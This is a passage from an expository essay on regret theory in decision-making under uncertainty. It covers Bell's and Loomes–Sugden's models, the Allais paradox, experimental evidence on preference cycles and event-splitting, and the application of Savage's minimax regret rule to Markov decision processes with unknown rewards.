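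The function f should increase, because falling further short feels worse. It is also natural for f to be concave, meaning that it gets flatter as z rises, so that falling short of the alternative by some amount hurts more than beating it by the same amount pleases. The anomalies depend on a third property, that f bends less sharply for rejoicing than for regret, so f″(d) > f″(−d) for every positive d. Then h curves upwards, and a difference of 10 counts for more than ten times as much as a difference of 1. The example has all three properties, with h(1) = 1.45 and h(10) = 19.21.

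The second property is easy to confuse with the third. Loomes and Sugden's model departs from expected utility when regret and rejoicing together grow faster than in proportion to the difference, even if regret is no stronger than rejoicing. Laciana and Weber write that the model departs from expected utility only to the extent that regret far exceeds rejoicing, but the formula for h doesn't support this. If f(z) = z − 0.01z², which increases as long as z is below 50, regret is stronger than rejoicing, but the squared terms cancel in h, leaving h(d) = 3d, and the person chooses as if they felt no regret. If f(z) = z³, regret and rejoicing are equally strong, but h(d) = d + 2d³ curves upwards and the choices change.

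### Insurance and lottery tickets

Many people insure their homes and also buy lottery tickets. In the standard theory, someone whose utility curve flattens as wealth rises will buy insurance at a fair price (one equal to the average payout) but refuse a lottery ticket at a fair price, and someone whose curve steepens will do the reverse. A curve that flattens below the person's present wealth and steepens above it would explain both purchases, but the bend would have to lie close to each person's present wealth, whatever that is.

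Regret can explain both even if v is linear. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of paying 10. A buyer gains 9 if it wins and loses 1 otherwise, so the average gain is zero. With v(x) = x and the same f as before, buying has a utility of 9.87 if the ticket wins and −1.25 if it loses, an average of −0.14. For someone who declines the ticket and then sees the result, the utility is −6.45 if it wins and 0.20 if it loses, an average of −0.47. Buying is better because declining risks a much larger regret.

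Insurance against a one in ten chance of losing 10, at a premium of 1, leads to the same calculation. If there is a fire, the insured owner is 9 better off than without insurance. If there isn't, they are 1 worse off. These are the same differences, with the same probabilities, as for the lottery ticket, so the advantage of buying is again 0.33 (one tenth of h(9), minus nine tenths of h(1)).

In general, the person buys either product at a fair price if h(9)/9 is greater than h(1)/1. This inequality holds whenever h curves upwards, so the result comes from the third property of f and would not follow from concavity alone. The person in the example would pay up to about 1.2 for either product, so the seller can make a profit.

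The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The same function implies that this person would pay about 40 for a one in a hundred chance of winning 100, which is worth only 1 on average. Regret has to grow more than proportionally with the amount missed, but an exponential function soon makes it grow too fast, at least if v is linear. Real lotteries have far larger jackpots relative to the price, so to fit them, f would have to grow much more slowly or v would have to flatten a good deal.

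### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais described a more direct conflict with expected utility in 1953. The dollar amounts below are from Laciana and Weber. In the first choice, most people preferred $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, most of the same people preferred a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

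No utility function over final assets is consistent with both preferences. Let the utility of receiving nothing be zero. The first preference means that the utility of $1 million exceeds 10% of the utility of $5 million plus 89% of the utility of $1 million. Subtracting 89% of the utility of $1 million from both sides shows that 11% of the utility of $1 million exceeds 10% of the utility of $5 million, which contradicts the second preference.

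Regret theory removes the contradiction. To see how, suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize, and the person values winning nothing at 0, $1 million at 10 and $5 million at 11. The value for $5 million is set low so that the two options in each choice have the same average value and only regret can decide between them.

In the first choice, the gamble pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, which is better than the certain million by a value of 1. Both options pay $1 million on tickets 11 to 99. On ticket 100 the gamble pays nothing, which is worse by 10. Tickets 1 to 10 therefore contribute 10 × h(1) = 14.5 in favour of the gamble, and ticket 100 contributes h(10) = 19.2 in favour of the certain million. The person takes the certain million because the one ticket that would leave them with nothing outweighs the ten on which they would miss out on a little more value.

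In the second choice, suppose different tickets win under the two options, say 1 to 10 for the $5 million and 11 to 21 for the $1 million. The first option is now better by 11 on ten tickets, and 10 × h(11) = 225.6. The second is better by 10 on eleven tickets, and 11 × h(10) = 211.3. Since the first total is larger, the person takes the chance of $5 million, as most people did. The person would make the same choice if the two options were independent draws.

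The general condition comes from adding the two preferences together. Write a for the value of $1 million and b for the value of $5 million, with nothing again at 0. The first preference requires h(a) to exceed 10h(b − a), and the second requires 10h(b) to exceed 11h(a). Adding them and cancelling gives

h(b) > h(a) + h(b − a)

One large difference must count for more than two smaller differences that add up to it. This is true whenever h curves upwards, the same property that explained insurance and lottery tickets. Laciana and Weber reach the same condition in a version of the model that has regret but no rejoicing and compares each result with the best one available. Earlier work had assumed, without giving a reason, that regret grows at an increasing rate, and they use the condition to justify that assumption.

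The common ratio effect, a related anomaly, has the same explanation. Someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer the larger prize when both chances are cut to a quarter, to 25% and 20%. If the prizes have values of 8 and 10, the average values are again equal. In the first choice, the certain prize has 20% of h(8), or 2.76, in its favour, and the larger prize has 80% of h(2), or 2.34. In the second choice, if the draws are independent, the larger prize has 3.03 in its favour and the smaller one still has 2.76.

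These explanations depend on which results occur together, which the standard theory ignores. In the second Allais choice, for example, the $1 million option could win on tickets 1 to 11, which include all ten tickets that pay $5 million. The odds and prizes would be unchanged, but the $5 million option would now be better by 1 on ten tickets and worse by 10 on one, exactly as in the first choice, so regret theory predicts that the person would take the $1 million option. If people still preferred the $5 million option when they could see this overlap, regret could not be the reason.

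Laciana and Weber also looked for a regret function of reasonable size that would produce the Allais pattern. They used a logarithmic utility for money and capped the regret correction at 10% of the utility it corrects, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary. Some combinations of the size and curvature of regret met these conditions, and the curvature in Loomes and Sugden's example fell in the middle of the range. They chose a moderately risk-averse utility function partly because of an experiment with 180 farmers by Finkelshtain and Feinerman (1997). The 46 moderately risk-averse farmers produced the Allais pattern, while the 112 strongly risk-averse and 22 risk-seeking farmers did not. This result fits Bell's model, in which regret can change a close decision but not one where v strongly favors one option, though it would also fit almost any other small correction to expected utility.

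### Whether a good adviser would ignore regret

Bell meant the theory to prescribe choices as well as describe them. He wrote that including regret might make expected utility "a more convincing guide for prescribing behavior to decision makers". On this view, people who knowingly give up money to avoid regret, and think the exchange worth it, have made no mistake, because they get something they want in return.

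Formally, the argument is that these people maximise expected utility over outcomes that consist of two amounts, what they receive and what the other option would have paid. In the first Allais choice, ending up with nothing means receiving nothing when $1 million was certain. In the second, it often means receiving nothing when the other option would have paid nothing too. Once these count as different outcomes, the two preferences no longer conflict. *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory* (Megiddo, 2011) makes the same kind of argument, that experiments do not contradict the axioms of expected utility if the description of an outcome includes regret about the alternatives and surprise given the prior probabilities.

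If an analyst can add a new feeling to the outcomes whenever somebody breaks the axioms, the axioms no longer rule out any behaviour. This objection is weaker against Bell's model than against the bare argument, because a single function f has to account for a person's choices about insurance, lotteries and Allais gambles. The model also makes predictions that could fail, such as the one about overlapping tickets.

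A practical objection is that a good adviser should help people ignore regret. The person who pays 1.2 for each ticket spends 20 more on a hundred tickets than they win back on average, and gets only protection from regret in return. The regret may also seem confused, and an adviser could explain that turning down a poor bet is sensible even if the bet happens to win.

The explanation may not remove the feeling, though. Bell (1983), in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, calls a decision wrong when another alternative would have produced a better outcome, and a person can be wrong in this sense without having reasoned badly. They may understand that nobody could have known and still wish they had bought the ticket. An adviser who leaves this feeling out because it isn't money makes the same omission as the standard theory, though it would be odd to ignore a predictable headache for that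 reason.

The objection is stronger when the client predicts the feeling wrongly. Someone who expects to feel regret for years but gets over it in a week has used the wrong f, and the adviser should say so. The adviser can correct f within Bell's model and would then recommend less protection. The adviser can also work out the best choice with and without f and tell the client what the difference costs. Some clients will probably decide, once they know the cost, that they can live with the regret.

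Bell's claim is much less convincing when one person feels the regret and another owns the money. A trustee who buys too much insurance to avoid feeling foolish is spending the beneficiaries' money on his or her own peace of mind. Bell's model may describe the trustee's choices very well, but the beneficiaries have no reason to accept those choices as advice.

### Paying to avoid regret, and outcomes that nobody reveals

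Bell's 1983 paper is about the premium people may pay to avoid consequences that produce regret. It also addresses two gaps in the basic model. Decision makers may not know the joint distribution of the options' outcomes, which mattered so much in the second Allais choice, and they often never find out what the forgone option would have paid.

The second gap changes the calculation for the lottery ticket. Most people who decline a ticket never learn whether it would have won, although someone who always plays the same number will learn this in a week when they didn't play. Suppose a person treats a result they never see as equal to its average. The average gain on the fair ticket is zero, so declining it without seeing the draw has a utility of 0, while buying it still has an average utility of −0.14. The person who bought the ticket when they expected to see the result therefore now declines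 it.

Insurance is different because a homeowner can hardly avoid finding out whether the house burned down. The owner then knows how both buying and not buying insurance would have turned out, so the case for buying is as strong as before. The model therefore explains why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets only if those who don't buy a ticket also learn the lottery's result.

The concavity of f also matters when declining a bet hides its result. Consider an even chance of winning or losing 5. If the person learns the result whether or not they take the bet, h(5) counts equally on each side and they are indifferent. If they learn it only by taking the bet, declining has a utility of 0 and taking it has an average utility of −0.69, because the regret after losing is larger than the rejoicing after winning. They therefore refuse the bet, even though v(x) = x and every unit of money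 is worth the same to them.

Bell concluded that risk aversion has two components, decreasing marginal value and regret aversion. The coin toss example involves only regret aversion. If v also flattened as wealth rose, the person would turn down the toss in both versions, and more firmly in the version with the hidden result. Comparing how people choose when they will and won't learn the forgone option's result is therefore one way to tell the components apart. When people always learn both results, their choices between two options depend on f only through f(d) − f(−d), so these choices cannot show whether regret is stronger than rejoicing.

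*Regret Theory and Risk Attitudes*, a later working paper from the business school INSEAD, tries this kind of comparison. It splits the risk premium into a resolution premium and a regret premium and estimates both from an experiment. The theory it tested implies that regret-averse people seek risk when the probability of a gain is low and avoid it when the probability is high, and that learning the outcome of the forgone option strengthens both tendencies. The results confirmed that regret aversion predominates but did not show the predicted attitudes to risk. This is a problem for the account of lottery tickets above, which relies on the same taste for long shots. People may well dislike regret, but not in the way needed to explain the anomalies.

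### Anand's challenge and Bell's reply

The economist Paul Anand questioned how regret could be measured. Anand (1985), in *Note—Testing Regret*, welcomed the theory as one of the few radical departures from expected utility, but did not think that Bell had proposed the most appropriate test of it. Anand thought that regret was probably widespread, but was concerned that other feelings, above all disappointment, could be confused with it. Bell, in *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, took Anand's worry to be that the sacrifice a person will make to avoid regret is harder to measure than the 1983 paper suggested.

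Disappointment comes from comparing a result with what one expected from the same gamble, while regret comes from comparing it with what a different choice would have given. Bell wrote about disappointment separately, in a 1982 working paper published as *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1985). In its example, a person who wins $10,000 in a lottery may be much happier if this was the top prize than if it was the lowest, even if there was no other option they could regret not choosing.

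The first Allais choice shows why Anand's worry is serious. Someone who takes the gamble and draws ticket 100 gets nothing after a 99% chance of winning at least $1 million. They will be bitterly disappointed, and they will also regret passing up a certain million. If they would have paid a large sum to avoid this result, we can't tell from the sum how much of it was to avoid regret rather than disappointment.

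In his reply, Bell placed regret among several psychological effects he had discussed. The definitions of regret and disappointment suggest a way to measure them separately. Disappointment depends only on the odds and prizes of the gamble a person chose. In the second Allais choice, changing which tickets win doesn't change those odds or prizes, so disappointment should not affect whether people switch. Regret should make them switch, for the reasons already given. Revealing or hiding the result of the forgone option can separate the two feelings in a similar way, provided the news doesn't also change what people expect from the gamble they took.

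Laciana and Weber found a second difference when they combined regret and disappointment in one model. To produce the Allais pattern, regret has to grow at an increasing rate as the gap between the result and the alternative widens, while disappointment has to grow at a decreasing rate as the gap between the result and what people hoped for widens. An experiment could check this by varying the size of each gap. Doubling it should more than double regret but less than double disappointment.

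## Regret theory after 1982, and how it differs from minimax regret

In Bell's model, when one option beats the other by d in some case, h(d) times the probability of that case counts in its favour. Loomes and Sugden published the same rule for choosing between two options in 1982, and Fishburn published a related but more abstract rule. A person who follows such a rule can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many economists would call this irrational, and much of the later work concerns it.

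### The versions of Loomes and Sugden and of Fishburn

Loomes and Sugden were colleagues at the University of Newcastle. Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, recalls that Loomes asked him at a tea break why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Sugden replied that he saw no real justification for it, because Savage's minimax regret was a consistent way of reasoning and could produce cycles in choices between two options at a time. Loomes later read about experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and sketched a theory that used regret to explain many of their results. He and Sugden learned of Bell's and Fishburn's work only when their own paper was nearly finished.

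Write xₛ and yₛ for what options X and Y pay in state s, which has probability pₛ. Under Loomes and Sugden's rule, a person prefers X if

Σₛ pₛ h(v(xₛ) − v(yₛ)) > 0

Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, replaced h(v(x) − v(y)) with a function Φ(x, y), the net advantage of receiving x when the other option would have paid y. Φ must rise with x, and Φ(y, x) must equal −Φ(x, y), so whatever counts for one option counts equally against the other. If Φ(x, y) is just v(x) − v(y), the theory reduces to expected utility. Its new predictions come from an assumption that this literature calls regret aversion. For any x > y > z,

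Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z)

Bell's explanation of the Allais choices also required one large difference to count for more than two smaller differences that add up to it.

Fishburn's theory also has a function of this kind, but it compares probability distributions instead of results in particular states. It weights each pair of prizes by the chance of the first prize under one gamble times the chance of the second under the other, as if the two gambles were separate draws. Which tickets win under which option therefore matters a great deal in Bell's theory and in Loomes and Sugden's, but not at all in Fishburn's.

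### A cycle of preferences, and choices among three options

Suppose a draw from three tickets decides what each of three options is worth to a person.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Every option has the same chances of the same values, so expected utility ranks them equally. But X beats Y by 10 on ticket 1 and falls short of it by 5 on each of the other two. With f(z) = 1 − 0.8ᶻ, as in the earlier examples, h(10) is 19.2 and h(5) is 7.7. The one large difference outweighs the two smaller ones, which total 15.4, so the person prefers X to Y. Similarly, they prefer Y to Z because of ticket 2, and Z to X because of ticket 3. Any h that curves upwards produces this cycle.

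The usual objection to such preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Someone who holds them would pay 0.1 to exchange Y for X, another 0.1 to exchange X for Z, and another 0.1 to exchange Z for Y. They would then have Y again but be 0.3 poorer, and the trader could repeat the cycle. Loomes and Sugden replied by extending the theory to larger sets of options. They showed that, under this extension, a person with cyclic preferences between pairs doesn't keep trading forever and can't lose everything to such a trader. The reply is plausible because someone who foresees the whole series of trades is choosing among three options, and preferences between pairs don't settle that choice.

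The simplest way to extend the theory is to compare each result with the best forgone result in the same state. Each of the three options then beats the best alternative by 5 on one ticket, falls short by 5 on another and by 10 on the third, so the person is indifferent among them and has no reason to pay for an exchange. Another way, Fishburn's, allows the person to randomise. Since Φ counts equally for one option and against the other, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that there is a mixture of the options that no single option beats. In this example the mixture gives each option a probability of 1/3. Against X, it gains as much from its chance of Z as it loses from its chance of Y.

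Economists have since derived regret theory from axioms, and Bonanno lists derivations by Sugden in 1993, Hayashi in 2008, and Diecidue and Somasundaram in 2017. The theory has to give up full transitivity, but it keeps a weaker form. If X pays at least as much as Y in every state and a person prefers Y to Z, then the person also prefers X to Z, because replacing Y with X cannot lower any term in the sum. Whether preferences cycle also depends on the shape of h and on which results occur together. If the options are independent and h(d) = exp(kd) − exp(−kd) with k > 0, preferences are fully transitive. The person then prefers the option with the higher ratio of average exp(kv) to average exp(−kv).

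### Matching results across states

Loomes tested the importance of matching in 1988, in an experiment that the economist Han Bleichrodt described at the session where Sugden spoke. One bet paid a prize on tickets 1 to 40 out of 100, and the other paid £12 on 60 tickets. When the £12 tickets were 41 to 100, so that the two bets never won together, the first bet's prize had to be £17.52 to make the bets equally attractive. When the £12 tickets were 1 to 60, it had to be £22.58. Anyone who cared only about average winnings would have said £18 both times. Regret theory predicts a gap in this direction, because the first bet wins by a smaller margin when the tickets overlap and needs a larger prize to compensate.

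Starmer and Sugden (1989) found similar shifts in common ratio problems, in which people switch to the larger prize when both chances of winning shrink. Some of their problems involved real gains and others real losses.

However, changing the matching often changes the display as well. In Loomes's overlapping version, the £12 appeared in two of the three ticket columns, while in the other version it appeared once. People may give a prize more weight because they see it twice, an effect called event-splitting. The second bet would then look better in the overlapping version, and the first would need a larger prize to match it, even if nobody felt regret. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people replace probabilities with decision weights, suggests how this could happen. If someone weighs each listed event separately, two 30% chances of £12 can carry more weight than one 60%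 chance.

An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the number of columns fixed. In one pair of displays that Bleichrodt showed, the columns cover 40, 40 and 20 tickets, and the first bet pays £20 in the first column only. The second bet pays £12 in the second and third columns of one display, and in the first and third columns of the other. Both displays list the £12 twice and give it a 60% chance, so they differ only in whether the two bets pay out on any of the same tickets.

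In *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested the two effects independently and concluded that the matching effects in earlier experiments, including their own, came largely from event-splitting. Humphrey (1995) confirmed this under both complete and incomplete information in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*. These results weaken Bell's explanation of the Allais choices, because that explanation implies that people will switch when only the overlap between tickets changes.

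The same difficulty affects recent research on salience theory, in which people pay more attention to states where the results differ sharply. Its predictions are very similar to those of regret theory. *Salience or event splitting* notes that in earlier tests of salience theory, the number of states shown changed along with the correlation between the results. Guhling (2026) considers event-splitting well documented but finds little experimental evidence on whether further splits make the effect stronger. The answer could matter in practice, for instance when a bicycle insurer decides whether to list one risk or several smaller ones in an offer.

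### Cycles in the laboratory

The evidence for cycles has held up better. It began with an anomaly called preference reversal. Most people choose a 97% chance of $4 over a 31% chance of $16, but most name a higher price for the second bet when asked what each is worth to them. Regret theory can treat this as a cycle in which people prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. The simpler explanation is that people use one method to choose and another to set a price.

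Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed an experiment in which a difference between choosing and pricing could not produce systematic cycles. They also ruled out two other possible causes, the methods used to obtain prices and the practice of paying participants for one question drawn at random. They still found cycles, in the direction that regret theory predicts.

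Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, describes a typical set of three options, which participants see in pairs. One pays £18 on tickets 1 to 30 out of 100, another pays £8 on tickets 1 to 60, and the third pays £4 for certain. Under regret theory the only possible cycle is to choose the £8 bet over the £18 bet, the certain £4 over the £8 bet, and the £18 bet over the certain £4.

On tickets 1 to 30, the choice between the £18 bet and the certain £4 has a single large difference, which the other two choices split into two smaller ones, £18 against £8 and £8 against £4. Regret aversion gives the single difference more weight than the two smaller ones combined, which favours the £18 bet over the £4. On tickets 31 to 60, the single large difference is between £8 and nothing, and it favours the £8 bet over the £18 bet. On the remaining tickets, the certain £4 has the same advantage over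 both bets, which cancels when the three comparisons are added. The total can therefore only favour the predicted cycle. Whether a particular person's choices form the full cycle depends on how close the three choices are for them.

Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, replicated the result in four new experiments. With the prizes above, 12.2% of participants made the predicted cycle in the original display and 2.2% made the opposite one. In a display that controlled for event-splitting, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting didn't cause the cycles. They also found that cycles were more common when a table lined up the options' results ticket by ticket than when each option was described separately. This fits the idea that people compare results within a state, but it also means the preferences depend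 partly on page layout.

Humphrey objected that the groups who saw different displays might have differed in their attitude to risk, since two of the groups answered the first problem differently even though it was displayed identically to both. Humphrey therefore gave every version to the same 80 people, mostly social science undergraduates. Each answered 60 questions on a computer and played out one of them, drawn at random, for real money. Twenty-one of the questions formed nine overlapping sets of three choices. In each set, between 7.5% and 17.5% of participants made the predicted cycle and at most 2.5% made the opposite one. Raising the prizes by about three quarters made little difference.

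Event-splitting seemed to explain part of the pattern. In the three sets where the middle prize was split in two in one question but not in another, the predicted cycle made up 39 of 240 responses, or 16%. In the six sets that avoided this, it made up 51 of 480, or 11%, and the opposite cycle appeared only three times. Humphrey concluded that regret theory, together with effects of the display, accounted for the data best.

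Birnbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, judged that the earlier evidence for intransitive choice, including the 1991 experiment, was not decisive. The main worry in such debates is that people choose somewhat randomly, and random slips need not produce the two cycles equally often. If someone ranks the certain £4 first, the £8 bet second and the £18 bet third, a single slip in the choice between the first and the third produces the predicted cycle, while the opposite cycle takes two. If this person slips in 15% of choices, the predicted cycle appears in 10.8% of cases and the opposite one in 1.9%. These figures look similar to the experimental results, and in every set of Humphrey's data that ranking was the most common or tied for most common.

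But other participants had rankings from which one slip leads to the opposite cycle. Across the nine sets, 417 responses were one choice away from the predicted cycle and 206 were one choice away from the opposite one. If everyone slipped equally often in every choice, predicted cycles would be about twice as common as opposite ones. The actual counts were 90 and 7, so a single error rate explains the results poorly. Error rates that differ between people or between questions could explain them better, since people are more likely to slip when they find two options almost equally good. The experiments show a real asymmetry, but regret is only one possible cause. Even in the set with the most cycles, 80% of participants made consistent choices.

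At the 2015 session, Loomes himself argued for moving beyond regret theory. He wanted models in which the same person may answer the same question differently at different times, and in which regret is one of many comparisons that might influence the answer. The economist Peter Wakker said at the same session that regret theory and its successors were still the only tractable quantitative theories that could accommodate preference reversals.

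### Experiments on anticipated regret

If people choose so as to avoid regret, their choices should depend on whether they expect to learn what they missed. Bonanno reviews several experiments on this point. In a 1996 experiment by Ritov, people made hypothetical choices between two lotteries with the same average payout. They chose the riskier lottery, which had the higher prize, more often when they expected to learn both results than when they expected to learn only the result of their choice. Zeelenberg and colleagues, also in 1996, offered a safer and a riskier gamble and always revealed the result of the chosen one. Participants who expected to learn the risky gamble's result whichever gamble they chose tended to choose the risky one, and those who expected to learn the safe gamble's result tended to choose the safe one.

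In a 1995 experiment that Bonanno also describes, Larrick and Boles had people play job recruits negotiating a sign-on bonus. Each recruit had an alternative offer of uncertain value. Recruits who would learn its value only if the negotiation failed were more willing to accept a low bonus, because an agreement protected them from finding out that they could have done better.

Real lotteries show a similar pattern. Zeelenberg told the 2015 session that anticipated regret was more closely related to people's intention to play the Dutch Postcode Lottery than to their intention to play the State Lottery. In the Postcode Lottery the winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can still find out that they would have won. This supports Bell's account of lottery tickets, which requires non-buyers to learn the result. These experiments are good evidence that people anticipate regret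 and act on it, but weaker evidence for regret theory's formula, because a person could dislike unwelcome news without giving large differences the extra weight that produces cycles.

### Regret theory and minimax regret compared

Sugden was right that Savage's rule can produce cycles too. Offered only X and Y from the three-ticket example, a person who minimises maximum regret chooses X, because X can fall short by at most 5 and Y by as much as 10. The same rule, which uses no probabilities, leads them to choose Y over Z and Z over X. With all three options available, each has a maximum regret of 10. Choosing each with probability 1/3 gives an expected regret of 5 on every ticket.

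For a choice between two options, Savage's rule is a limiting case of regret theory. Short beats Careful by 8 under r1 and loses to it by 1 under r2. If h(d) = dᵏ for positive d, Short is the better choice when the probability of r1 exceeds 1/(1 + 8ᵏ). This threshold is 11.1% for k = 1, 1.5% for k = 2 and 0.2% for k = 3. As k grows, the largest difference eventually determines the choice at any nonzero probability. Someone with an extremely steep h would therefore choose almost exactly as the minimax rule prescribes.

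More moderate functions leave a large difference between the two theories. Let v(x) = x and f(d) = 1 − exp(−0.4d), a function chosen for illustration, not estimated from data. Then h(8) is 32.49 and h(1) is 1.82, so the person prefers Short when the probability of r1 is above 1.82/34.31, or about 0.053. Without regret, the threshold is 0.111. If the probability of r1 is 0.01, the person prefers Careful under regret theory, but Short is still the minimax regret choice.

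| | Regret theory | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Needs one for each state | Uses none |
| Treatment of the states | Averages over all of them | Considers only the worst |
| Meaning of regret | A felt cost that changes the value of a result | A shortfall in value, felt or not |
| Comparison | With the one forgone option, in the basic version | With the best option in each state |
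| Choices between pairs | Can form cycles | Can form cycles |
| Effect of a new option | Depends on how the theory extends to larger menus | Can reverse the ranking of existing options |
| Careful or Short | Short if r1 is more probable than about 0.053 | Short at any probability |

Savage's rule also has no counterpart to rejoicing, because the best option in a state has zero regret no matter how much better it is than the others.

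Regret theory and minimax regret differ less in how they treat menus when regret theory compares each result with the best forgone one. Suppose r1 has a probability of 0.3 and Detour, worth −1 under r1 and 12 under r2, is added to the menu. With the same f, Short was better than Careful before Detour was added, but now Careful is better than Short (−42.6 against −52.3). This is the same reversal that Chernoff objected to in Savage's rule, but here the person doesn't end up with Careful, because Detour scores higher than both, at −15.3.

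Someone who feels regret can defend this reversal by saying that passing up Detour would hurt, and would hurt more after choosing Short. A user of Savage's rule can't offer that defence without adding a claim about feelings. But because the rule doesn't depend on feelings, it is easier to apply to a policy for a machine or a public body.

### Who should get the credit

Bonanno attributes the minimax regret rule to Savage's 1951 article, and regret theory to work by Bell and by Loomes and Sugden three decades later. Regan and Boutilier, who applied the rule to MDPs with unknown rewards, also trace it to Savage.

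Savage's minimax regret rule is easy to credit to Bell by mistake, because the rule and Bell's regret theory both use the word "regret" and compare a result with what another choice would have brought. Even careful writers explain one with ideas from the other. Bonanno, for example, introduces minimax regret as a rule for people who anticipate regret and choose the action that best protects them from it. That motive belongs to Bell's theory and is not part of Savage's definition.

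Bell deserves the credit to the extent that he gave a reason for caring about the forgone option, namely that people feel regret and will pay to avoid it. But he did not propose minimising the largest shortfall. His decision maker weights possible regrets by their probabilities, and may accept a large one if it is unlikely enough. Bell's theory would lead to Savage's rule only if regret grew so steeply with the shortfall that probabilities hardly mattered, and no experiment described here supports that assumption.

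The attribution also affects which evidence is relevant. The findings on event-splitting and cycles are evidence for or against Bell, Loomes and Sugden's account of how people choose. They don't bear on whether a planner who lacks probabilities should limit the worst shortfall, which still depends on the arguments about menu dependence, common units and the neglect of probabilities.

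## Minimax regret enters Markov decision processes, 2001–2009

Savage's rule requires only the shortfall of each option under each possibility. In an MDP those shortfalls are hard to calculate because there are so many policies. Even an MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, unmixed policies, and the server problem, with 90 states and 10 actions, has 10⁹⁰. In 2009 two groups in Canada independently published methods for applying the rule to MDPs with unknown rewards.

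### Robust planning before 2009

Regan and Boutilier cite earlier maximin methods by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and by Iyengar, all of which deal with uncertain transition probabilities. The planner works backwards through time. For each action in each state, it finds the transition probabilities that give the worst expected outcome, then chooses the action for which that outcome is best. It can treat the states separately as long as the unknowns in different states are independent.

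Maximin is simpler still when only the rewards are unknown and the user gives a lower and an upper limit for each one. Visitation frequencies are never negative, so every policy is worth least when every reward is at its lower limit. The planner can therefore find the maximin policy by solving one ordinary MDP with the lower limits as rewards. The drawback is that the upper limits do not affect the choice. If the short route is worth between 1 and 10 and the long one is worth 2, maximin selects Careful, and it would still select Careful if the short route could be worth as much as 1,000.

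Xu and Mannor had already tried to soften this pessimism in the conference paper *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*. Their method computes all the policies that best trade off performance under the user's best guess against performance in the worst case. Xu (2009) tests such policies in the McGill University doctoral thesis *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, using a machine that wears out through seven conditions over 20 steps. At each step, the owner either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it at an uncertain one. The policy based on the best guess was cheapest on average when the guess was right, but its costs varied widely and rose sharply when the guess was too optimistic. The worst-case policy was too cautious even when every running cost turned out higher than the guess. Policies between the two did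 better, but the owner still has to decide how much weight to give the worst case.

In 2007, Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* proposed another compromise between optimism and pessimism. The user supplies probabilities for the unknown parameters and chooses a confidence level, such as 90%. The planner then scores each policy by the highest value it reaches with at least that probability. If r2 has a probability of 5%, Short scores 10 and Careful scores 2, so the planner selects Short. If r2 has a probability of 20%, Short scores only 1, so the planner selects Careful, even though Short's expected value is 8.2.

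The percentile criterion can be optimized efficiently for some probability distributions but is highly intractable for others, according to the later journal article *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*. Normally distributed rewards are an easy case. A policy's value is then also normally distributed, and the level it reaches with 90% probability is the mean of that distribution minus 1.28 standard deviations. This level is a concave function of the visitation frequencies, so standard methods can find its maximum.

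Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile criterion is not fully Bayesian and gives no bound on performance. Without a bound, the planner in the example would choose Short when r2 has a probability of 5%, even if Short were worth −1,000 under r2, because the criterion ignores the least favourable 10% of cases.

Minimax regret came to MDPs from research on single decisions. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields applied it in 2004 to auctions in which the buyer cares about more than price. Boutilier, Patrascu, Poupart and Schuurmans used it in 2006 for a person who chooses once among many options, when the computer has only partial information about that person's utility function. Both groups showed how to find a minimax regret option without listing all the options, and Regan and Boutilier adapted the technique to policies.

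### Two papers with one definition

Regan and Boutilier, at the University of Toronto, wanted a planner that could produce a good policy before the user had specified every reward, and that could use regret to decide what to ask the user next.

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, started from situations where people judge a strategy by comparison. For example, an investor who wants to beat the market may count the same growth as a success or a disaster depending on how others did. Xu and Mannor define "parametric regret" as the performance gap between a strategy chosen before the rewards are known and the best strategy chosen afterwards. Regan and Boutilier define the regret of a policy in the same way, and both papers minimise the maximum regret over a polytope of reward functions.

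Both papers also assume that the transition probabilities are known. Xu's example is choosing a route through a road network, where the driver knows where each road leads but may not know how long it will take. Xu also gives a small example in which minimax regret and maximin lead to different choices. One action has a reward between 0 and 3, and the other has a reward between 1 and 2. The maximin choice is the second action, while the minimax regret choice is to toss a fair coin between them, which reduces the maximum regret from 2 to 1.

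A policy in these papers may depend on the whole history, but Xu proves that this cannot lower its maximum regret. For any such policy, another that depends only on the current state has the same visitation frequencies, and therefore the same value under every reward function and the same maximum regret. The argument requires that the agent never observes its rewards, because otherwise the history would contain information about which reward function is true.

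Xu and Mannor consider a second criterion, for users who have probabilities for the rewards, which minimises a weighted sum of the mean and variance of the regret. Minimising the mean alone is the same as maximising expected value, because the value of the best policy under each reward function doesn't depend on the user's choice. The variance makes a difference under the least favourable prior for Careful and Short. All mixtures of the two then have the same mean regret, but only the mixture that gives Short a probability of 8/9 has the same regret under both reward functions, and therefore zero variance. The criterion selects this mixture, which is also the minimax regret policy.

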